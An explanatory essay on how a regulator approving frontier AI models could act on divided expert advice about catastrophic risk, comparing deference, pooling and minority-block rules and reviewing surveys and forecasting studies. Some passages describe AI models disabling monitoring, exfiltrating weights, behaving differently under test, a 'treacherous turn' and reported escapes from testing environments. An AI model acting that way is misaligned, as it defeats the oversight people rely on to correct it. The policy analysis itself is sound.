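# Expert disagreement about catastrophic AI risk in decisions to approve frontier models

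## Approval decisions for frontier models and the two rules in dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the limit of current capability. A small number of companies train such models, which include those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Some legislators want a public authority to decide, model by model, whether a company may train or deploy a frontier model. Such an approval decision can permit, refuse, limit or delay the training or deployment. The authority would seek advice from experts, who disagree about whether these models could cause a catastrophe, so it would need a rule for acting on divided advice. It could weigh every credible view or defer to its most influential reviewers.

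### Frontier models and two kinds of catastrophe

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to define frontier models for regulators. It defines them as highly capable foundation models (models that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate. Many of the proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model has the dangerous capability, so a regulator would often have to act on a suspicion.

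Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. This is misuse risk, the risk that people use a model to cause mass harm. Suppose a man with a grudge and one year of university biology wants to start an epidemic. He gets past the refusals that the developer trained into the model. For three months the model does only what he asks, explaining each failure in his makeshift laboratory until he succeeds.

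The same list includes evading human control through deception. This is loss-of-control risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions and nobody can stop or correct it in time. Suppose a developer sets several hundred copies of a model to work on the company's own software. The monitoring system slows the work, so the copies alter it to report nothing. They also send the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to servers outside the company. When the engineers notice, they can no longer stop the model by switching off the company's machines.

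An expert can consistently rate one of these risks high and the other low, because misuse requires a malicious person and a safeguard that fails, while loss of control requires a model with certain tendencies, whoever is using it. Neither scenario has happened, but some elements of each have. Singer and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and have got into external databases without authorisation. Experts disagree about how far such incidents count as evidence of a coming catastrophe.

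### Approval regulation and its fit with AI

Many proposals for AI licensing take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine this analogy in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation by two linked powers. The regulator makes a firm test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

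Approval regulation requires both experiments and a permission that depends on their results. A 2023 US executive order obliged developers to report certain test results to the government, but it tied no permission to those results, so it was not approval regulation. A licence that a firm can get without experiments does not qualify either. Together, the two requirements change what firms do long before any decision. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm would ask of itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. A firm with other products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion.

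*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI licensing, recounts the disaster that led the United States to adopt this system. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

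Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the arrangement would transfer easily. A drug regulator deals with a molecule that it can identify and that stays the same from one patient to the next. A model is less fixed, because its developer or a customer can fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of data) or build software around it that lets it do more. Either change can alter the risk, which makes it unclear whether the original approval still covers the model. Danger can also begin before release, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product, whereas an abandoned drug mostly goes unused.

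Their more fundamental objection is that AI's risks are harder to measure than a drug's. Drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. For liver damage, for example, they have standard measures and can count how often it occurs in a large trial. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI to cases the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. They think AI may be worse, since nobody can be sure the list is complete. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its faults, tends to find faults that somebody has already imagined. Similarly, banking supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better under test than in use.

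Enforcement also worries them. Even the FDA struggles to get all the studies it asks for. Firms promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. An AI regulator would have to detect training runs that a company chose not to report, some of them abroad. But large runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide, so a regulator could look for those.

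Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest of these difficulties. They do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop its methods, and they expect AI testing to improve too. But they concede that trial and error is a poor way to learn if the error is a catastrophe.

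Expert disagreement is so important here because of the measurement problem. A larger trial can often settle a dispute between drug reviewers about liver damage, but a regulator of frontier models cannot run a trial large enough to count catastrophes. It has to use judgement to estimate the risk from test results, and different experts will judge differently. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the most restrictive response, and their warning bears on any rule for handling such judgements.

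### Stages at which a regulator could require approval

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic about the fit. It argues that few companies can afford to train the most capable models and that all of them go through much the same phases, which gives a regulator natural places to intervene. Its schematic borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft designs. An imaginary agency, the Federal AI Administration, would oversee any model whose training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. In the first of five phases, the company consults the agency informally and reports how much computation it plans to use. The other four contain the substantive decisions.

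Before training a model, the company applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model's design and data, sets out a timetable, and shows how it will keep the model safe and the data centre secure. It must also predict how capable the model will be at set points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. The main argument for requiring approval this early is that someone can steal a model even if the company never releases it.

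**During training**, the company tests the unfinished model at those points and compares the results with its predictions. If the model exceeds them, the company must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten its safeguards. The agency can also stop the run. The schematic's example is a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. The company and the agency also write down the requirements the finished model must meet and the experiments that would show it meets them.

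Before release, the company runs the experiments and argues from them that the model meets each requirement. Where no single test can settle a requirement, the company offers a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones. If satisfied, the agency issues a deployment card listing the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal.

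After release, the company and the agency keep testing the model as new techniques appear. The company also reports incidents, and inspectors visit. The agency can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

Experts would be answering a different question at each stage. Before training, they can only judge a forecast, because the model does not exist yet. Before release they have test results, and afterwards they have a record of use. Waiting improves the evidence but reduces what a refusal can achieve. If a company has let the public download the weights, revoking its certificate will not remove the copies people already have.

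Only models above the computation threshold get any of this scrutiny. No model exceeded it when *Certified Safe* appeared. By May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three that did, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). More efficient training could leave a dangerous model below the threshold, and *Certified Safe* itself lists this among the main difficulties.

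Under the schematic, a Board makes the decisions for most projects above the threshold. It consists of independent machine-learning experts, senior agency officials and any consultants the Board requests. Choosing the members does not settle what the Board should do when its members disagree.

### The law in December 2026

No American state with a law on frontier models makes release depend on a regulator's permission. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. CSIS found that Illinois requires independent audits, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Singer and colleagues describe the purpose of the California law as gathering evidence, so that later policy need not rest on guesswork alone.

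The European Union supervises general-purpose models but does not require developers to get a license for each one before release. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European AI Office can also place a smaller model under the same duties. The Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws.

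Federal review of frontier models in the United States is nominally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release. Ten days later, the government used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. On this basis, Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the White House can already veto releases and does so without a predictable procedure. In early December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines under a non-binding accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

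*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals before Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model: the MONITOR Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. Only MONITOR would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If any of these bills becomes law, an official will eventually have to decide on a model that the advisers disagree about.

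### The rival rules

Suppose each reviewer *i* states a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the model, if approved, will cause a catastrophe within some fixed period. Let *L* be the highest probability the regulator will accept.

Under the **deference rule**, the regulator approves the model if the most influential reviewers put the risk at or below *L*, and refuses otherwise. An influential reviewer is a person or body whose judgement settles the decision in practice, even if others are better informed. The regulator may listen to everybody else, but their views cannot change the outcome. If the influential reviewers disagree, the rule gives no answer without a tie-break.

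Under the **weighing rule**, the regulator considers every credible expert's view and does not discount any of them because the expert lacks influence. An expert is credible if their competence, reasons and independence on the specific question give the regulator grounds to take their view seriously. The same person can be both credible and influential. The two rules can lead to different decisions only when there is dissent, meaning a credible view that conflicts with the one the regulator proposes to act on.

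"Weighing" is still too vague to apply, and it has two main versions. The **pooling version** combines the experts' probabilities into one by a stated formula. The simplest is a weighted average:

*P* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>*

The weights *w* add up to 1, and the regulator approves if *P* is no higher than *L*. The choice of weights matters a great deal because pooling becomes deference if the regulator gives one influential reviewer a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

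Under the **minority-block version**, the regulator fixes a number *k*, smaller than a majority, and refuses approval whenever at least *k* credible experts put the risk above *L*, without averaging their estimates. Setting *k* at 1 gives every credible expert a veto.

Suppose a company applies to release a new model to the public. The regulator accepts a risk of at most 1%, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, and appoints five credible reviewers.

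- Reviewer A heads the government's testing institute, and the minister who signs approvals has never gone against A's advice. A's team spent six weeks trying to get useful help with weapons out of the model and failed. A puts the risk at 0.1%.
- Reviewers B and C, a security engineer and a professor of machine learning, find those tests convincing and each say 0.2%.
- Reviewer D, a biosecurity specialist, expects users to break the safeguards within months of release and says 2%.
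- Reviewer E studies how models behave when they can tell that they are under test. E thinks this one could tell, gives the good results little weight, and says 5%.

If the regulator defers to A, it approves the model. If it pools the five estimates with equal weights, it gets (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 1.5%, which is over the 1% limit, so it refuses. It also refuses under a minority block with *k* set at 2, because D and E are both above the limit.

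Suppose the company runs further tests that partly reassure E, whose estimate falls to 2%. The average falls to 0.9%, so pooling now favours release. The minority block still prevents it because two reviewers remain above the limit.

| Rule | E says 5% | E says 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to A | Approve | Approve |
| Pool with equal weights | Refuse (1.5%) | Approve (0.9%) |
| Block if two of five object | Refuse | Refuse |
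| Defer to E | Refuse | Refuse |

Pooling is sensitive to the size of each reviewer's risk estimate, so one very high estimate can lead to the rejection of an application that four other reviewers support. The minority block depends only on how many reviewers' estimates exceed the threshold, and E's revision from 5% to 2% does not change its result.

In the last row of the table, the minister trusts E instead of A. Deference then leads to refusal in both cases, and in the second it is stricter than pooling. Deference is therefore not always more permissive than weighing. Its result depends on whom the minister trusts, so a new minister could reverse the decision without any new test results.

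## What the experts disagree about and by how much

Published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by more than those of the five invented reviewers, whose highest estimate was 50 times the lowest. People in the field use "P(doom)" to mean the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is one from which humanity never recovers, such as extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists as the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero.

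The views of two outspoken people are little guide to what everyone between them thinks. Surveys are more informative, but their questions are rarely the one a regulator has to answer about a particular model.

### Surveys of AI experts

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of machine-learning authors. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Field warns that results even a few years old may no longer hold.

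Field's own survey is much smaller but gives more detail on people's reasons. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

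These clusters are tendencies and do not split the field into two parties. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares total 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but sorting experts into believers and sceptics would hide this overlap.

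| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups nearly agree about whether the drives will emerge but differ much more about whether humans could still switch the system off. However, the safety researchers' averages come from about ten people at most, most of whom had been through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

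Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation). The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

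Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That would give a regulator a reason to discount the sceptics, but the survey does not establish that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the concern may come first. Field also had each respondent read either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on respondents' views, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, which a sceptic could use as a reason to discount their views.

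The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since started a much larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and surveys them roughly every month. It also asks members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, the same questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

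One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

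The two groups were similarly close on how much AI will change society by 2040. Experts gave an 11% chance that its impact will rival the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. Superforecasters had raised their expectations roughly twice as much as experts had since the previous summer.

Experts can agree that AI will be powerful and still disagree about how dangerous it is. The institute's summary of this wave gives no probability of catastrophe, and an impact on the scale of the rise of humans could be good or bad. Most of the experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

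LEAP's results also need careful reading. A forecast that panellists will agree about something is not quite a forecast of the thing itself, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it handled a question of this kind. Even short-range forecasts go out of date quickly. The median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task any model would complete with 80% success would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

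### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters did not converge

The institute's earlier projects dealt with catastrophe directly. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The AI experts thought extinction from AI this century was much more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other, even though both had incentives to make persuasive arguments. Some readers thought the disagreement persisted because the participants had many other questions to answer and might never have thought hard about AI.

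*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt, in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with annual world output below $1 trillion or a population below 1 million.

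The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants who changed their minds did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well, because each group could summarise the other's case accurately.

Participants then looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. The arithmetic limits what any crux can do. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the forecast drops to 6.2%. If it does not, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal the starting point:

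0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If a participant expected an event that would lower their forecast, their forecast would already be lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that, for the same reason, two people who expected one question to settle their dispute would already disagree less.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theory but said real demonstrations would move them. If years of progress produced no such finding, the concerned group would worry somewhat less. Yet the researchers calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups were mostly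 waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to see whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI would seek power.

The gap shrank when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. Both groups also thought it likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

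Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also readier to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this might be special pleading, unless the concerned group reasons the same way on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Both comments seem fair, but neither gives a regulator a way to tell which group is right.

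The study cannot show how far apart experts are in general, because the researchers chose people who disagreed. They found the concerned participants through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a serious danger. The study does show that a regulator should not count on eight more weeks of discussion to produce a consensus.

Experts may not need to agree on the number, though. Several sceptics found their own forecasts alarming. One thought policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

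### What more testing could settle

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, labels the opposing sides "doomer" and "boomer" and sorts their disagreements by whether the disputed premises concern definitions, facts, causes or morals. A regulator should also look at differences in the experts' time horizons and in the evidence they have seen, because it can address both.

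Testing helps most with **facts about the model**. Reviewer D, in the earlier example, expected users to break the safeguards within months. The regulator could pay skilled people to try to break them for that long before it decides. Reviewer E suspected that the model had recognised the tests, so engineers could repeat them in conditions closer to ordinary use and see whether its behaviour changed. These experiments will not remove all doubt, but both reviewers could say in advance which results would change their estimates.

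**Theories of how AI will develop** are much harder to test. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives two reasons to expect AI to take over important decisions from humans. Competition will push companies to delegate more decisions to AI, since those that keep slow humans involved will lose business. Training may also produce systems that seek resources and self-preservation as a means to other goals. Laboratory tests can show whether a current model behaves this way, but they provide almost no evidence about how companies will compete in 2040.

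Even a dramatic result may not settle which theory is right. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects took that incident as proof that current models already pose a substantial risk of loss of control. The newsletter's author accepted that it had happened but replied that such behaviour points to more moderate disasters and does not generalise to extinction.

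Experts differ on the **meaning of "catastrophe"**, and no test can settle which definition is right. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call harms catastrophic if they affect about 10% of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. Growiec and Prettner note that P(doom) usually refers to human extinction this century. A cyberattack that shut down one country's hospitals and killed 100,000 people would meet neither definition, yet a regulator would presumably want to prevent it. The regulator can remove this source of disagreement by writing down a threshold, such as a number of deaths, before asking anyone for a probability.

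Risk estimates also depend on the **time horizon**, so the regulator has to specify one. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics seemed fairly unworried about the risk by 2100 but nearly as worried as their opponents about the next thousand years. If one reviewer is thinking of the first year after release and another of the next 20, their numbers will differ even if they agree about everything else.

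Experts also differ in their values, which can reverse a decision even when the probabilities stay the same. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk from AI a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. A planner with realistic risk aversion would spend heavily to reduce the risk, and may prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk remains. If the planner's utility can grow without limit, great wealth can outweigh the chance of extinction.

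People's values and factual beliefs tend to be correlated. Field found that respondents who wanted AGI soon mostly thought we could turn off a misbehaving system (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it did not (1.8). If the regulator asks reviewers only whether to approve the model, it will not know which part of the answer is a forecast and which part is a preference, so it should ask separately for the probability of catastrophe.

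The last source of disagreement is **access to information**. Company researchers see models that the public cannot, which is why Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that ignoring their warnings is reckless. Critics reply that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours incumbents. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British government's AI testing institute, according to a BBC story in Nairobi Law Monthly. More tests by the company would do little to settle the dispute if nobody else saw the results. Giving every reviewer the same access to the model and the test records could reduce the disagreement even without new experiments.

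### Evidence about misuse and about loss of control

Most of the surveys and forecasts above concern loss of control, or extinction from any AI-related cause. A regulator should not assume that experts are as divided about misuse, because experts can break that risk into parts and find evidence on several of them.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year would seriously try to use a new model for a mass-casualty attack. One in 20 would get past its safeguards, and the model's help would raise each of those people's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The expected number of additional attacks per year is

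1,000 × 1/20 × 1/10,000 = 0.005

or roughly a 0.5% chance of one attack. All these figures are invented, but specialists could argue about each of them with some knowledge. Police and intelligence agencies know something about how many people attempt such attacks. Red teams can measure how often the safeguards fail. Biosecurity researchers can give novices a harmless laboratory task, with and without the model, and compare their success. If a red team found that one attacker in five got through, the estimate would rise to 2%, and everyone could see why.

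Cybersecurity experts also have records of actual attacks. By September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had reported that AI was beginning to assist attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither group has a case in which an AI model helped someone cause mass death, so both still have to extrapolate the last step of the calculation.

Experts have to extrapolate more of the steps that would lead to loss of control. A model would need a tendency to act against its developer's intentions and an opportunity to do so. People would then have to fail to notice, or notice too late to stop it. The July 2026 incidents are evidence about the early steps, but less evidence about whether people could regain control of a more capable system, because both companies could pause some of their evaluations and add monitoring.

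A red-teamer can do much of what a malicious user would do, but when the danger comes from the model itself, Reviewer E's doubt about good test results applies. Grey and Segerie describe a possible "treacherous turn", in which a system appears to share its developers' goals during training but shows other priorities after deployment. Experts differ in how seriously they take this possibility. Testing will therefore probably bring estimates of misuse risk closer together, while estimates of loss-of-control risk may stay far apart, even among equally careful reviewers. The regulator should collect the two estimates separately, because a single figure would hide which risk the reviewers disagree about.

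### The risk that one model adds

What the regulator needs to know is how much approving one model, with its particular safeguards, would change the risk:

*A* = *P*(catastrophe if it approves the model with these safeguards) − *P*(catastrophe if it refuses)

Both probabilities must cover the same period and use the same definition of catastrophe. The earlier example instead used the probability *p* that the model itself would cause a catastrophe. The added risk *A* equals *p* if refusal removes that danger and changes nothing else. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, an attacker will use that one, so *A* is smaller than *p*. *A* could even be negative if defenders would have used the model to repair software flaws. But a regulator should be wary of this reasoning, since every company could use it to excuse its own release.

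A forecast for the whole century contains very little information about the risk from any one model. The concerned group's 20% by 2100, spread evenly over 75 years, comes to about 0.3% a year. If 20 frontier models appeared each year and shared that risk equally, each would account for about 0.015%, but there is no good reason to divide the risk evenly. The model under review could account for much of the 20%, or for almost none of it if nearly all the risk comes from models that nobody has built yet.

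A low forecast for the century doesn't settle whether to approve a model either. The sceptics' 0.12% covered only extinction and permanent collapse, so they might still think a regulator should refuse a model because it is too likely to help somebody kill 100,000 people.

Long-range forecasts also include a guess about what regulators will do. Six concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates, and three of them did so because politicians and ordinary people were paying more attention to the danger once GPT-4 had come out. A regulator that relaxed its standards because the estimates fell would weaken one of the reasons they fell. Some critics think such numbers are too unreliable to use in policy, and whether a good forecasting record makes them more reliable is also disputed. Even an accurate forecast for 2100 would not establish the risk from the particular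 model under review.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. He was writing after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about AI. In the same post, Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, but he worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity.

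Someone with Hubinger's general position could, without contradiction, support a release today and oppose one several years from now. Suppose, using figures that are not Hubinger's, that the risk of extinction is 0.01% in the first year and doubles every year. Over ten years it adds up to about 10%, and half of that falls in the final year. If each year's risk came from one model, a regulator with a 1% limit would approve the first seven models and refuse the eighth, which would carry a 1.28% risk. A regulator that used Hubinger's 10% as an estimate for the current model would badly misread him.

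The regulator would also need to ask him some questions before using his view in an approval decision. He might use "low" for a risk above or below the regulator's limit, so the regulator would need a number from him. His 10% is about extinction, which leaves out smaller catastrophes. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also says the estimate applies if proper safeguards are missing, so the regulator would want his estimate for the safeguards the company proposes.

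His worry about self-improvement raises a harder problem. A model might be harmless to its users and still help its developer build a dangerous successor much sooner. If reviewers count only the harm each model does directly, they could approve a whole sequence of models without ever considering their combined risk. But reviewers who count everything that later models might do have to forecast the future of AI, which experts disagree about. The regulator has to tell its reviewers how much of that later risk to include. For a model that the company will use in its own research, the regulator could ask for separate estimates of the direct risk and the risk from speeding up the next model.

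## Which expert views count as credible

Once a regulator has settled its questions, it has to decide whose answers to count, and that choice can determine the outcome. If the regulator in the five-reviewer example ruled that D and E were not credible, every remaining estimate would be 0.2% or lower, and it would approve the model whether it pooled the estimates or counted objections. A regulator could adopt the weighing rule and still get the answer it wanted by choosing which experts to call credible. It needs a credibility test that it can state in advance and apply to every expert.

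### Expertise and its substitutes

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. An expert on a subject holds a large body of true beliefs about it and has the skills to work out true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone many people believe is an expert, rightly or not.

A regulator cannot apply the first definition directly, because it does not know which beliefs about catastrophic risk are true. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", in which the person knows the evidence on a question and how leading researchers interpret it, even if their own answer is wrong. Credibility in an approval decision has to be closer to this weaker sense, so a regulator that calls a view credible certifies only that it has grounds to take the view seriously.

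The credibility of an expert's view depends on competence, reasons and independence, each judged for the specific question. Competence is knowledge of the matter and skill in judging it. An expert may be competent to say whether users will break a model's safeguards but not whether the model hides its abilities during testing. Reasons are evidence and arguments that other people could examine. Independence means that the expert has no large stake in the answer and did not simply copy it from someone else.

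Fame and seniority are easy to see but may not indicate how accurate an expert's judgments are. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews attempts to use them. Weighting experts by their scientific citations can produce combined estimates with very poor statistical accuracy. In a study of six expert panels, experts gave higher ratings to colleagues with more experience and stronger publication records, but these ratings did not predict who would answer test questions well.

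Institutional power is no better a guide to credibility. Reviewer A's advice always prevails because of the minister's habits, which are not evidence of A's competence. Agreement with the majority can also mislead. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* gives the example of Marshall and Warren's theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which began as a marginal view and became the consensus.

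### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, without first becoming an expert. He examines five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A regulator is better placed to make this choice than Goldman's novice because it employs scientists and can demand documents.

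A novice can't easily judge experts' arguments directly, because only a specialist can check many of the premises. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first has greater expertise. He is warier of speed and fluency, which a well-coached witness can fake. A regulator can reduce the influence of speed and fluency by making experts answer each other in writing, and its own scientists can check some of the premises.

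**Agreement** is worth less than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. He makes the point with Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should change a probability. If A calls a model safe and B agrees, then

new odds of safety = old odds × *P*(A says safe | safe) / *P*(A says safe | unsafe) × *P*(B agrees with A | safe) / *P*(B agrees with A | unsafe)

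Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that the model is safe, and Reviewer A is three times as likely to call a safe model safe as to call an unsafe one safe. A's verdict that the model is safe raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If Reviewers B and C had run their own experiments and were just as reliable, their agreement would raise the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. But in the example they relied on A's tests. If those tests would have convinced them just as easily had the model been unsafe, their agreement leaves the probability at 75%.

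A second expert can add evidence without running a separate experiment. They could look for faults that the first expert missed in their own tests, and agree only after finding none. The regulator should therefore ask people who agree what they checked. The same goes for pessimists. If ten researchers fear loss of control because they all found one essay convincing, the regulator does not have ten pieces of evidence. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

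Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them are vouching for the candidate's methods and basic beliefs. Credentials can show that someone knows machine learning or virology, but they are much weaker evidence of skill in estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

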